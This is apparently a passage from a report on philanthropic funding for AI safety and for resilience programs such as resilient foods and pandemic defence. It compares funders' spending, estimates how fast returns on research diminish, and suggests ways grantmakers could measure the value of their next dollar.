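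Other money has gone to organisations and funds that already existed. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces 2025 commitments from several funders to expand FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. A donor with no grantmakers can also rely on another funder's. *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces OpenAI's commitment of $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund that already supports independent researchers.

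### Computing power and AI labour

Money could replace scarce people more directly if AI systems did the research. Resolution expects most of its impact to come from automation. It initially set out to raise $100 million to $150 million, and would seek at least ten times as much if it could show many automated investigations progressing in parallel. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss the broader case for philanthropic spending on AI labour in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026).

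If each of the 200 supervisors in the invented field could also direct $500,000 worth of AI labour a year, absorptive capacity would rise by $100 million, to $340 million, with no new hires. If each could direct $5 million worth, capacity would instead rise by $1 billion, and the shortage of people would hardly limit spending.

AI systems already produce new mathematical proofs and run experiments, so some alignment research can be automated now. The difficulty is telling real progress from apparent progress. Resolution thinks that current systems still lack the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that some of their mistakes will be very hard to catch. It hopes to catch more of them by checking theory against experiments, but is not confident that automation will work in time. If a supervisor needs as long to check $100,000 of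 AI output as to guide one junior researcher, buying AI labour adds very little capacity. How much money alignment research can absorb in the next few years may depend more on how long checking takes than on how many people the field recruits.

### Planning for a flood of money

Many donors expect the supply of money to grow much faster than the supply of people. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at its stock-market debut price. The promise covers charity in general, and AI safety may receive only a small part. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. 80,000 Hours warns that limited grantmaking capacity could delay much of the new money for years.

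If funders expect far more money later than the field can absorb, saving a dollar becomes less valuable and building capacity now becomes more valuable. Each additional supervisor lets the invented field use another $1.2 million a year. For a funder who expects such a surplus in 2028, training a supervisor in 2026 could be worth more than any research the same money would buy.

The new money might also fail to arrive. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and notes that several of the field's main donors are heavily exposed to AI. After such a loss, an organisation that had tripled its staff would have to shrink again, having already gone through all the difficulties of growing fast. One commenter on Chen's questions thought the loss might matter less because money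 for AI safety would be worth less then, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

### How resilience programs absorb money

Alignment research has to train or attract most of its experts, but many resilience programs can hire theirs from established professions. Denkenberger and colleagues make this claim about resilient foods, and for research they are probably right. At $300,000 per person per year, the whole $100 million food program would pay for about 330 person-years of work, a tiny demand on the world's agronomists and chemical engineers. A call for proposals is the natural way to find these specialists, who would bring laboratories, colleagues and senior staff with them.

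Calls for proposals still take grantmakers' time. A single call can bring in 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours. Reading each for two hours takes 1,000 hours, about half a working year, before anyone checks references or negotiates a budget. Coefficient paused a call for proposals on AI governance partly to free its staff to find founders. This is a small amount of work for a $100 million program, but a field with only a handful of full-time staff would have to find the reviewers first.

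Outside experts are also less suited to the planning. A chemical engineer can work out how to turn a paper mill into a sugar factory, but someone else has to persuade a ministry to adopt, update and rehearse the plan. That requires officials' time, which a donor can't buy, and contacts that take years to build. If the people who can do this are scarce, the elasticity of substitution for planning may be well below 1, even though it is high for laboratory work.

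A field's growth rate also limits how quickly it can spend money. If a field spends $1 million in its first year and doubles its spending every year, it takes seven years to spend a total of $100 million. Denkenberger and colleagues want a shorter schedule for food, so they would need either faster growth or to send most of the money through universities and companies outside the field.

Biosecurity, which includes pandemic defences, is the nearest documented case of a resilience effort short of capacity. Coefficient Giving gave $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026, and still names staff time as the main limit on the team that handles both biosecurity and AI safety. These figures include outbreak prevention, so they overstate its spending on resilience. Even so, its biosecurity giving more than doubled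 in both 2025 and 2026 while staff were scarce, which suggests that a funder with experienced people can double its giving every year.

The work on resilient foods up to 2022 seems to have been limited more by a lack of money. Volunteers did most of it, so people were willing to work before anyone could pay them. The first few million dollars would therefore probably have funded useful work at once. This is much weaker evidence that the full $100 million would have done so, because a volunteer group can't simply become a program a hundred times as large.

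### Equipment and stocks

Buying equipment requires few people with scarce skills. Once engineers have designed a shortwave receiver, a manufacturer can build 4,000 as easily as 400, and the last may cost less than the first. If each receiver serves the same number of people, returns stay constant until every region has one, then drop to almost nothing. The cap model applies here too, except that the cap comes from completing the task.

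People are not spread so evenly, however. The planned network of 4,000 receivers would reach 80% of the world's population, or about 6.4 billion people, an average of 1.6 million per receiver. If each receiver serves the area within 40 kilometres, or about 5,000 square kilometres, the network would cover at most 20 million square kilometres. The remaining 1.6 billion people live on about 115 million square kilometres of land outside Antarctica, at about 14 per square kilometre. A receiver there would reach around 70,000 people on average, less than a twentieth as many. A sensible buyer would serve the densest areas first, so returns would fall somewhat over the first 4,000 receivers and steeply after that.

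Factory capacity can also limit very large orders. A program to buy protective masks for every essential worker in the world might need more than existing factories could make in a year, and a rush of orders would raise the price. Spreading the purchases over several years would avoid much of this, as it does with hiring. Stockpiled supplies also expire, so a program needs money every year to maintain full coverage.

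These limits are much easier to check than the number of good supervisors in a research field. A funder can ask suppliers for a price and a delivery date, and can count how many people remain without cover. The funder can therefore estimate the return on the next dollar for a resilience program that consists mainly of purchases, without assuming that returns are logarithmic. If returns are constant, having spent almost nothing so far does not make the program's next dollar more valuable.

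## How much each field already spends, and what should be counted

Unless returns are constant, a funder needs to know how much a field already spends to estimate what the next dollar will achieve. Philanthropists gave AI safety about $570 million in 2025 and may give it almost $2 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, spends about a fifth as much on biosecurity as on AI safety. These figures can change several-fold depending on what a funder counts, and most of the choices about what to count favor one field over the other.

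### Money and people in AI safety

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Forecasts of this spending go out of date quickly. In March, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically during the year, because creating new organisations would compete with existing grantees for staff time.

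The table adds the other funders in Manifund's *AI safety funder bulletin*, updated on November 1, 2026. Most of the 2026 figures are targets or estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 2025 figure leaves out unpublished grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | estimate; includes biosecurity and other areas |
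| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | target from a hiring page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | upper limit; also covers other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million | target; over $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | some grants go to causes other than AI |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million | forecast; no results published yet |
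| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million | fund publishes no annual totals |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2026 figure is an estimate |
| Four smaller funders | $7 million | $33 million | some pass on money from funders above |
| Total | $566 million | $1.85 billion | |

The overlaps that can be traced are small. BlueDot Impact, one of the four smaller funders, gets some of its money from Coefficient, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund has sent $2.8 million through Manifund this year. Removing both would cut the 2026 total by less than 1%. Longview's overlap is harder to trace because it mainly advises other donors, who may report the same grants. The estimates for the OpenAI Foundation and Longview matter more than the overlaps, since the 2026 total falls to $1.4 billion without those two funders.

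The table also leaves out governments and the AI companies' own safety teams. Britain's AI Security Institute runs The Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million, but some of its backers are already in the table. In the United States, AI Forge, a joint program of two federal research agencies, offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power for work on the safety and security of AI agents, which it values at $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a much smaller fund. Four large AI companies and several philanthropies have given it a little over $10 million since 2023, and it appears to be winding down.

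Spending inside AI companies is probably the largest gap in these figures. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay for the OpenAI Foundation, Zaremba writes that AI companies are investing substantial resources in model safety, but gives no amount. When Anthropic had 164 employees, the safety teams at four AI companies together cost roughly $32 million a year, assuming each researcher costs about twice their salary. Anthropic now has 5,300 employees, according to Pollard. If a twentieth of them worked on alignment at $600,000 each, the company would spend about $160 million a year on them before computing costs. That is as much as Coefficient gave to technical AI safety in 2025.

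About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. These totals are sums of rough guesses for about 120 organisations, based on their staff pages and published research, and probably miss some people at large companies. For example, they include 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, whose team may have had more than 40.

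A similar count in 2022 found about 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The technical workforce therefore grew by about 26% a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly 750 in 2026. Coefficient's annual commitments have grown about sixfold since 2024. On a logarithmic curve, a sixfold increase in field size cuts the marginal return by 83%, whereas two years of growth at 26% cut it by only 37%. Either hiring has sped up a lot since the last count, or much of the new money has yet to turn into research, in which case headcount is a better guide to the work already done and money is a better guide to the work researchers will soon do. Higher salaries and spending on computers would also widen the gap between funding and headcount.

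### Money for resilience programs

Resilience has no single budget. Pandemic defence is already a large field, while preparation for losing food or electricity has barely begun. Coefficient Giving reports its biosecurity and AI commitments together, so the two can be compared directly.

| Coefficient's annual commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
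| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by early September, or about $220 million at a yearly rate |
| Ratio | 5.6 | 5.4 | about 4.5 |

Only part of the biosecurity money pays for resilience. The Coefficient Giving letter describes a four-part plan: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that are harder for pathogens to spread in, systems that detect unknown pathogens, and drugs and vaccines that developers can produce quickly. All four would help society withstand an outbreak. But Coefficient also works to reduce the risk from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules. To the extent that this work stops anyone from making them, it is prevention, like alignment research. If half of the biosecurity money were for resilience, Coefficient would be spending about nine times as much on AI safety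 as on pandemic resilience.

Denkenberger and colleagues' figure of less than $1 million for resilient foods covers the years up to 2022. ALLFED's work spans more than one organisation. ALLFED UK (2024) describes itself as an independent charity with a close relationship to the international organisation, and has its own trustees and annual report.

The age of the estimate matters because the field is so small. If resilient foods have received $1 million a year since 2022, the cumulative total is now about $5 million. On a logarithmic curve, the next dollar would then achieve a fifth of what Denkenberger and colleagues calculated. Leaving out $4 million would change an estimate for AI safety by about a tenth of one percent.

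Direct spending on resilience to the loss of electricity and industry was even smaller, totaling less than $100,000 by 2021. BlueDot Impact offers grants of up to $200,000 to individuals who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity, so a single grant could be twice that total. At $100,000 per person per year, the $1 million for resilient foods pays for ten person-years of work, compared with about 1,100 person-years in AI safety in 2025 alone.

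The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has a grant program called AI resilience, which uses "resilience" much more broadly than this report does. Zaremba lists four areas: preventing engineered pandemics, protecting critical computer systems, making AI models safe, and studying AI's effects on young people. The first two are mostly resilience, although the first includes prevention. The third includes alignment research, and the fourth fits neither field.

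In June 2026 the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under this program. As of November 1 it had not published a list of recipients, so outsiders cannot divide the money among the four areas. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates $250 million for 2026 and counts all of it as AI safety. Counting it all as pandemic defence instead, on a literal reading of the program's name, would more than double the biosecurity figure. An equal split would put about $63 million in each area, but there is no particular reason to expect one.

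### Total to date or spending per year

Logarithmic curves require a cumulative total, and limits on staff require an annual one. Many comparisons use annual spending for everything because it is easier to find, and this is harmless if the two fields have grown at the same rate. If annual spending has always grown by the same factor r, then

cumulative total = latest year's spending × r ÷ (r − 1)

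Cumulative spending is only 1.5 times the latest annual figure in a field whose spending triples every year, but 11 times that figure in a field whose spending grows by 10% a year. Comparing annual spending therefore makes a fast-growing field look larger than its past work justifies, which favours funding the slower-growing field.

AI safety funding has grown so fast that the $3.5 billion recorded in Manifund's database Trace, with grants going back to 2007, is only about twice the amount expected in 2026. Biosecurity giving at Coefficient has grown at least as fast, so counting total rather than annual funding hardly affects a comparison between those two programs. It could matter a lot for food if donations have stayed near the same low level for years.

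The $3.5 billion is also more than the $3 billion, or 500 whole careers, that Denkenberger and colleagues assumed for the field's eventual size. AI safety already has more than 1,000 people, though few have completed a career in it.

Some past spending is no longer worth much. Alignment research on the systems of 2016 may be of little use for today's models, and masks bought that year have expired. Discounting older spending probably lowers the AI total only modestly, because most of the money is recent. The bulletin's figures for 2025 and 2026 alone come to $2.4 billion.

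### How wide to draw each field

Coefficient gave $157 million to technical AI safety in 2025. Its total was $351 million including security and fieldbuilding, or $409 million by the bulletin's count, which counts two funds in full. Including other funders, AI safety received $566 million. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar looks 3.6 times as productive when current spending is counted as $157 million rather than $566 million, so the narrow count favours alignment research. Even the $157 million includes technical work that is not alignment research.

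A funder can count either all spending on AI safety or only spending on alignment research, as long as the estimated benefit covers the same work. The 3% gain that Denkenberger and colleagues assumed from a doubling is for AI safety as a whole. Combining that 3% with only the money for alignment research would credit alignment research with the benefits of other safety work. A funder who counts only alignment research therefore needs to estimate separately how much doubling it would achieve, which would presumably be less than 3%.

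Almost any field looks neglected if a funder defines it narrowly enough. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports work on AI systems that accept correction from people, has awarded about $207,000 in grants and prizes so far. If corrigibility were a separate field with no other funding, it would be smaller than resilient foods. But other alignment researchers also work on corrigibility, and their results reduce what the fund's next grant can add.

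The same test applies to resilience. Respirators don't help in a food shortage, so money spent on pandemics uses up few of the good opportunities in food. It makes sense to give the two programs separate curves, even though a single curve for all of resilience would look more symmetrical next to AI safety. Radios and government planning could help in either kind of disaster, so a funder should count money for them in both fields.

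### Related work by companies and governments

Counting only dedicated spending makes a field look small and an extra dollar look valuable. If Denkenberger and colleagues had included $30 million of company spending on mushrooms and gas-eating bacteria, their cumulative total for food would have been about 30 times as large. The gap between dedicated and total spending is wider for pandemics. Governments already spend billions of dollars a year on disease surveillance, medical stockpiles and vaccine research, so a complete count could make pandemic defence a larger field than AI safety.

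AI safety also overlaps with other work. Companies that train models to follow instructions are doing alignment research, but they are also developing a product that customers want. University researchers study the reliability of ordinary machine-learning systems without thinking of it as AI safety. Leaving out such work favours alignment research, just as leaving out commercial mushrooms favours food resilience.

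A reasonable rule is to count related spending to the extent that the program would otherwise have to pay for it. A company that builds a bacterial protein plant for fish feed has done some of the engineering that a food program needs, but none of the planning with governments. A dollar of commercial spending might therefore count as 20 cents, or as nothing for a project that consists only of planning. The rule requires judgement, but a funder can at least apply it equally to both fields. A funder who counts the AI companies' in-house teams but ignores commercial food research biases the comparison towards resilience, whichever curve they use for diminishing returns.

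### Promised money and spent money

Most of the 2026 figures are commitments, some of which will take years to spend. Coefficient's grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI add about $138 million to its 2026 total but provide only about $58 million a year.

The gap is wider at the OpenAI Foundation. By late September it had approved over $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs but paid out just under $200 million, according to figures collected in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. If the same proportion applied to the estimated $250 million for AI resilience, only about $67 million would have reached recipients.

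Money already spent is the right measure of how much work the field has done, but using it alone makes AI safety look smaller and so favours alignment research. A donor deciding where to give now should mostly use commitments, because a project that already has funding is no longer available to the next donor. Commitments count for less when they depend on conditions the recipient may not meet, as part of Resolution's grant does. The choice of measure matters little for food and electricity, since neither has large outstanding commitments in the published figures.

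### Expected giving by AI shareholders

The largest uncertainty about future field size comes from people and institutions that own shares in AI companies. In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. A payout of 10% a year would be roughly $40 billion in annual giving (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). The estimate covers all causes and assumes that both companies list their shares in 2026.

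Only Anthropic has gone public. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 18 and began trading the next day. In September, OpenAI ruled out a listing this year, as The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported. The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027. It is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, and has lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion after weak interest from investors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

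*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three main sources of the giving expected from Anthropic and its staff. The values below use the November 23 closing price of $87.64.

| Source | Approximate value | How firm it is | When money can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | company has transferred the shares to a fund it owns | no timetable announced |
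| Employees' pledges and the company's matching shares | $70 billion | outside estimate of shares pledged | mostly from spring 2027 |
| Seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118 billion | not legally binding; founders can withdraw it | restrictions last up to a year |

A little may arrive sooner, because staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*). Other money may take longer, because employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but don't have to pay any out each year. The amounts also change with the share price. Between the first day of trading and the following Monday, the estimated value of the fund and the employee program fell by $12 billion, more than six times all the AI safety giving expected in 2026.

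The three sources total about $262 billion. If their owners gave away 10% a year, charities would receive about $26 billion, but nobody knows how much of it would go to AI safety.

| Share of giving that goes to AI safety | New money per year | Compared with the 2026 total of $1.85 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.26 billion | 14% |
| 10% | $2.6 billion | 1.4 times |
| 50% | $13 billion | 7 times |

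The last row shows what would happen if Anthropic's donors divided their money as Coefficient does. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to handle much of the new giving. Coefficient expects to give about $2 billion across all causes in 2026, over half of it for AI safety. With the same split, biosecurity would get about 11% of the donors' money, or almost $3 billion a year, so funding for pandemic defences would also far exceed its present level.

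The company's early gifts suggest a lower share. Canelakes lists $440 million in recent commitments, mostly for research on AI's effects on jobs, a fellowship at nonprofits, and charities in the San Francisco area. Only $40 million relates to AI safety, and it is for political advocacy by a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. These gifts are weak evidence of how employees and founders will give, because they will make their own choices. Pollard reports that charities for global health and animal welfare are also courting them.

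Expected giving counts towards field size if alignment has a deadline. If AI safety giving stays at its 2026 level for the next five years, the cumulative total will rise from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion. Adding another $13 billion a year over those five years would bring it to $78 billion. For food and electricity, even a thousandth of one year's $26 billion in new money could change the field completely, because that would be $26 million, close to the full $30 million package for the loss of industry.

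## Evidence on how fast research returns fall

A funder who knows how much a field has spent still needs a value for η. Studies of research usually report a different exponent, b, where total output grows as x^b. The marginal return is then proportional to x^(b − 1), so

η = 1 − b

Square-root returns have a b of 0.5, and logarithmic returns are the limit as b falls to zero. Many published estimates for research, when converted to values of b, lie between 0.25 and 1. That range is too wide to settle a comparison between fields of very different sizes, and none of the estimates comes from work on catastrophic risk.

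### More money for the same researchers

The most direct evidence comes from comparing what researchers produce in years when they have more money and years when they have less. *Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* (Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2018), a preliminary conference paper, followed 240 lead researchers in science and engineering at a small, highly selective American university from 2000 to 2010. The study credited a publication to a grant if the grant had paid a doctoral student or postdoc who co-wrote it with the lead researcher and published it within about two years.

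When a researcher's total funding rose by 10%, their number of papers rose by 3.3%, so b is 0.33 and η is 0.67. The average impact factor of the journals that published them, a measure of how often a journal's articles are cited, fell by 1.1%. Weighting each paper by its journal's impact factor lowers b to 0.22 and raises η to 0.78. At that η, doubling a researcher's funding cuts the return on the next dollar by 42%.

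Comparing different researchers gives a much flatter curve, with an η of 0.43 for papers weighted by impact factor. Better researchers win more money, so some of the apparent effect of money in this comparison is due to talent. A grantmaker who plots grantees' output against their budgets will have the same problem.

The fall in returns also depends partly on how funders divide the money. For a researcher with $500,000 a year, the fitted model predicts 2.9 papers if the money comes from two equal grants and 3.4 if one grant supplies 95% of it. The average impact factor is also nearly 80% higher in the second case. Each grant requires its own applications and progress reports, so a funder may get more from the same budget by making fewer, larger grants.

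Arora, David and Gambardella (2000), whom Mairesse and colleagues cite, estimated b at 0.6 for scientists who applied to an Italian biotechnology program, which makes η 0.4. Both estimates describe extra money for people who already do research. A funder can also pay new people, and if they are equally able and work on different problems, the field's marginal return need not fall that year. The steeper estimates therefore suit alignment research better than resilient foods, because senior alignment researchers are scarce.

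### Duplication and depletion

A larger budget in a single year lowers returns because researchers duplicate one another's work and funders accept weaker projects. This section calls both effects duplication. Returns also fall over the years because researchers have already solved the easier problems, which is depletion. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways of measuring the two with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced long before his work on AI risk:

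annual growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is the level of a technology, I is the research effort in that year and θ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the year's effort less than doubles the year's progress, and η for annual spending is 1 − λ. If β is above 0, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder to achieve.

Davidson (2022), in *Social Returns to Productivity Growth*, a report for Open Philanthropy, sets λ at 0.75. The annual η is then 0.25, so doubling a year's spending lowers the marginal return by 16%. Davidson thinks λ could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1 and knows of no data that settle it. For depletion, he uses a much steeper curve, on which the 100th researcher-year finds a hundredth of a new idea and the 200th finds a two-hundredth. That is an η of about 1 for cumulative effort. Together, the two assumptions give

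marginal return = c · (annual spending)^(−0.25) · (cumulative spending)^(−1)

Under this formula, the expected jump in AI safety giving from $566 million in 2025 to $1.85 billion in 2026 lowers the marginal return by about 26% through duplication. If giving then stays at $1.85 billion a year for five years, duplication gets no worse, but the cumulative total rises from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion, so depletion lowers the return by a further 73%. A funder who applies a logarithmic curve to annual spending is using the depletion exponent where the duplication exponent belongs. If one field spends a thousand times as much per year as another, duplication makes its marginal return 5.6 times lower, while the logarithmic curve would make it a thousand times lower.

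But depletion may not be the stronger effect. Erdil and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found weakly diminishing returns from a growing stock of ideas, and another that found fairly strong diminishing returns from adding research effort at any one time. If those results are right, annual spending matters more, and past spending less, than Davidson's numbers imply. AI safety's sudden growth would then lower its returns more, which is another reason to spread grants over several years.

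### Ideas that get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), provides the best-known evidence of depletion. They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it, with effort defined as spending divided by the wage of skilled workers. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold. Across the US economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity also fell for most of the crops they studied and in more than 85% of the companies in their sample.

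Bloom and colleagues report β, which needs converting. If λ is 1 and research has gone on long enough for the starting level not to matter, adding up the equation over time gives

A ∝ (cumulative research)^(1/β), so η = 1 − 1/β

| Output | β | η, if the level of output is what counts |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.4 | 0.71 |
| Corn yields | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.78 to 0.86 |
| Soybean yields | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.74 to 0.84 |
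| Wheat yields | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.73 to 0.85 |
| Company sales | 1.1 | 0.09 |
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | −4 |

Chips have strongly increasing returns on this measure, because a 1% gain now adds far more transistors than it did in 1971. If returns are measured in percentage gains instead, η is 1 in every row. The logarithm of A grows with the logarithm of cumulative research for any value of β, and β determines only how large a gain each doubling of research brings. Davidson's η for depletion is also 1 because he uses percentage gains, defining an idea as a 1% rise in productivity.

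Returns to risk reduction could fall even faster. Suppose research halves a risk whenever it would have doubled productivity. Each halving removes less risk than the one before, so η becomes 1 + 1/β, or about 1.3 with the β for the US economy. The same history of research is therefore compatible with an η of 0.7, 1 or 1.3, depending on which measure of output risk reduction resembles, and nobody has data on that.

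Research input is also hard to define. The estimated fall in chip research productivity grows from 18-fold to 347-fold when only Intel's research is counted instead of the whole industry's. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count of researchers in a new field often grows much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. They add that in many data sets, no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than a model in which effort has no effect. Davidson suspects that the data of Bloom and colleagues exaggerate the growth in researchers, and therefore how fast returns fall.

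Long-run trends also can't separate duplication from depletion. If effort and technology both grow at steady rates, technology's growth rate divided by effort's equals λ/β, so strong duplication with weak depletion fits the data as well as the reverse. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 in their main results and try 0.75 as a check. Davidson's 0.75 is an assumption taken from that check.

### Young and mature fields

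Returns may fall more slowly in young fields, and alignment research and work on resilient foods are both young. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, the source of the square-root result mentioned earlier, used data on publications in nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. According to Cotton-Barratt, it compares the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. In the early phases, four times as many contributors meant about twice as many first-rate ones, an η of 0.5. Later, the number of first-rate contributors grew roughly with the logarithm of the total, so η was 1.

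The pattern was the same in mathematics as in physics, which is some reason to think it holds beyond experimental science. But the ratio between the growth of effort and the growth of results fluctuated a lot, so a planner who measured it over one decade could be badly wrong about the next. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* also found constant or even increasing returns in mathematics when output was measured by new formulas and theorems of any quality. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of first-rate contributors tracks progress well. That number may share a weakness with Rescher's count of prizes, because people tend to call only a few of their contemporaries first-rate, however many deserve it.

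Medical research is a more recent example, and its output is much closer to risk reduction. Bloom and colleagues compared falls in deaths from cancer and heart disease with the number of publications and clinical trials. Research productivity fell over the period as a whole, but for two categories of cancer research it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before declining. They suggest that in some areas new ideas get easier to find at first. If alignment research or resilience is still in such a phase, η could be below zero for now, and neither the logarithmic nor the square-root model would describe its returns.

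### How grantmakers choose a value

Open Philanthropy derived its η of 0.375 for GiveWell's recommended charities from GiveWell's projections of how much it could spend at different standards of cost-effectiveness. In 2020 GiveWell found about $210 million of opportunities at least ten times as cost-effective as giving cash to very poor people. If η is 0.375, lowering the standard to eight times should raise that amount to $380 million. For 2021 GiveWell expected to find about $400 million at the lower standard, which implies an η of 0.35. The agreement is encouraging, but both values of η depend on GiveWell's own estimates, and Open Philanthropy calls the projections quite uncertain.

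A planning spreadsheet by Open Philanthropy uses 0.375 for spending on health in poor countries and on incomes in both poor and rich countries, and 0.5 for spending on health in rich countries. The curves describe annual spending, so they leave out the depletion of opportunities over time. This omission matters little for malaria drugs, which children need every year, but it matters more for research, because a result only needs to be found once.

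For AI safety, the exponents are guesses. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast funders should spend to get a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks. In the model, money buys research and influence over AI developers, with diminishing returns to each year's spending. A separate setting determines whether research becomes cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates. By default, the cost of research doesn't change, so depletion has no effect on it, whereas in Davidson's model depletion is the main cause of falling returns.

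Cook and Corlouer conclude that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. The recommended rate is higher when returns diminish less, and they urge users of their model to enter their own values. The chance of success in the model is an S-shaped function of research and influence, so the exponent for annual spending isn't the steepness of the whole curve. Readers can work out that steepness from the results for different amounts of starting capital. The score in the table is roughly the probability that AGI goes well.

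| Starting capital rises | Gain in score | Average gain per extra $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| from $40 million to $400 million | 5 points | 1.3 points |
| from $400 million to $4 billion | 22 points | 0.6 points |
| from $4 billion to $40 billion | 35 points | 0.1 points |

With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase would add the same number of points. The average gain per dollar falls only by half between the first and second ranges, which corresponds to an η of about 0.3, and more than sixfold between the second and third, which corresponds to an η of about 0.8. These values follow from the inputs that Cook and Corlouer chose, so they are no evidence about real alignment research. But they show that a model's curve can be fairly flat at one field size and steep at another, so a funder who takes a single η from the model could be wrong at both sizes.

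### What carries over to alignment and resilience

The studies of science support diminishing returns to research and give little support to constant returns over a large expansion, but they are much weaker evidence that η is exactly 1. For a year's extra spending in a field that can recruit new people, an η between 0.25 and 0.7 seems more plausible. For cumulative spending, a reasonable starting point is an η near 1 in a mature field and 0.5 in a young one.

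All these values could be wrong for risk reduction. A hundred alignment papers might make advanced AI no safer if developers use none of them, and one method that developers adopt might matter more than the rest of the literature. If most of the benefit comes from a few crucial results, publication counts understate η, because the number of crucial results grows more slowly than the total. If safety instead requires combining many partial results, publication counts could overstate η.

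Nobody has measured the returns curve for alignment research. Researchers could track an intermediate output, such as how many hours an expert needs to break a model's safeguards, and compare it with the effort spent on defences. But the models change every few months, and measuring effort by counting researchers would leave out the computing power they use for experiments.

Too little has been spent on resilient foods to measure how fast returns fall. ALLFED's survey contains predictions about a much larger budget, but there are no results to check them against. Experience from crop research helps with only part of the program, because better yields are little evidence of whether a government will follow a plan in a famine.

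### Comparing the last grant accepted with the first refused

A funder can learn more about the value of its next dollar from its own grant decisions than from any of these exponents. The weakest grant it accepts shows roughly what its last dollar achieved, and the best application it refuses shows what the next one would. A grantmaker with programs in both fields could compare the best refused application in each and fund the better one. This is a practical way to equalize marginal returns, a rule Oehlsen describes as one of Open Philanthropy's two key frameworks for global health and wellbeing. The comparison doesn't require an estimate of η, but reviewers still have to judge both applications on a common scale of risk reduction per dollar.

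If the budget changes, the same records also give an estimate of η. Let q₁ be the quality per dollar of the weakest accepted grant when the budget is x₁, and q₂ its quality when the budget is x₂. Then

η = ln(q₁ ÷ q₂) ÷ ln(x₂ ÷ x₁)

Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have grown sixfold since 2024. If its weakest accepted grant were now half as good per dollar as it was then, η would be about 0.4, and if it were a sixth as good, η would be 1. To estimate the change, Coefficient could have reviewers score a sample of borderline applications from both years without knowing the year or the decision, so that a gradual change in standards wouldn't distort the result.

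Comparisons across years mix duplication with depletion, but a funder can separate them. How quickly quality falls down the ranking within one year shows what a larger budget would buy that year. To detect depletion, the funder can compare grants at the same place in the ranking every year, such as the last grant a $50 million budget would have funded. If the grants at that place get worse from year to year, good projects are running out faster than new ones appear.

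Reviewers' scores are predictions, so the funder should later check what happened to applicants above and below the funding cutoff. A grantee's success doesn't show that the grant made the difference, because many grantees would have found money elsewhere. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) found that winning a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health raised a scientist's publications by only 7% over five years. Rejected applicants who never did the work are better evidence than successful grantees of what more money would have bought.

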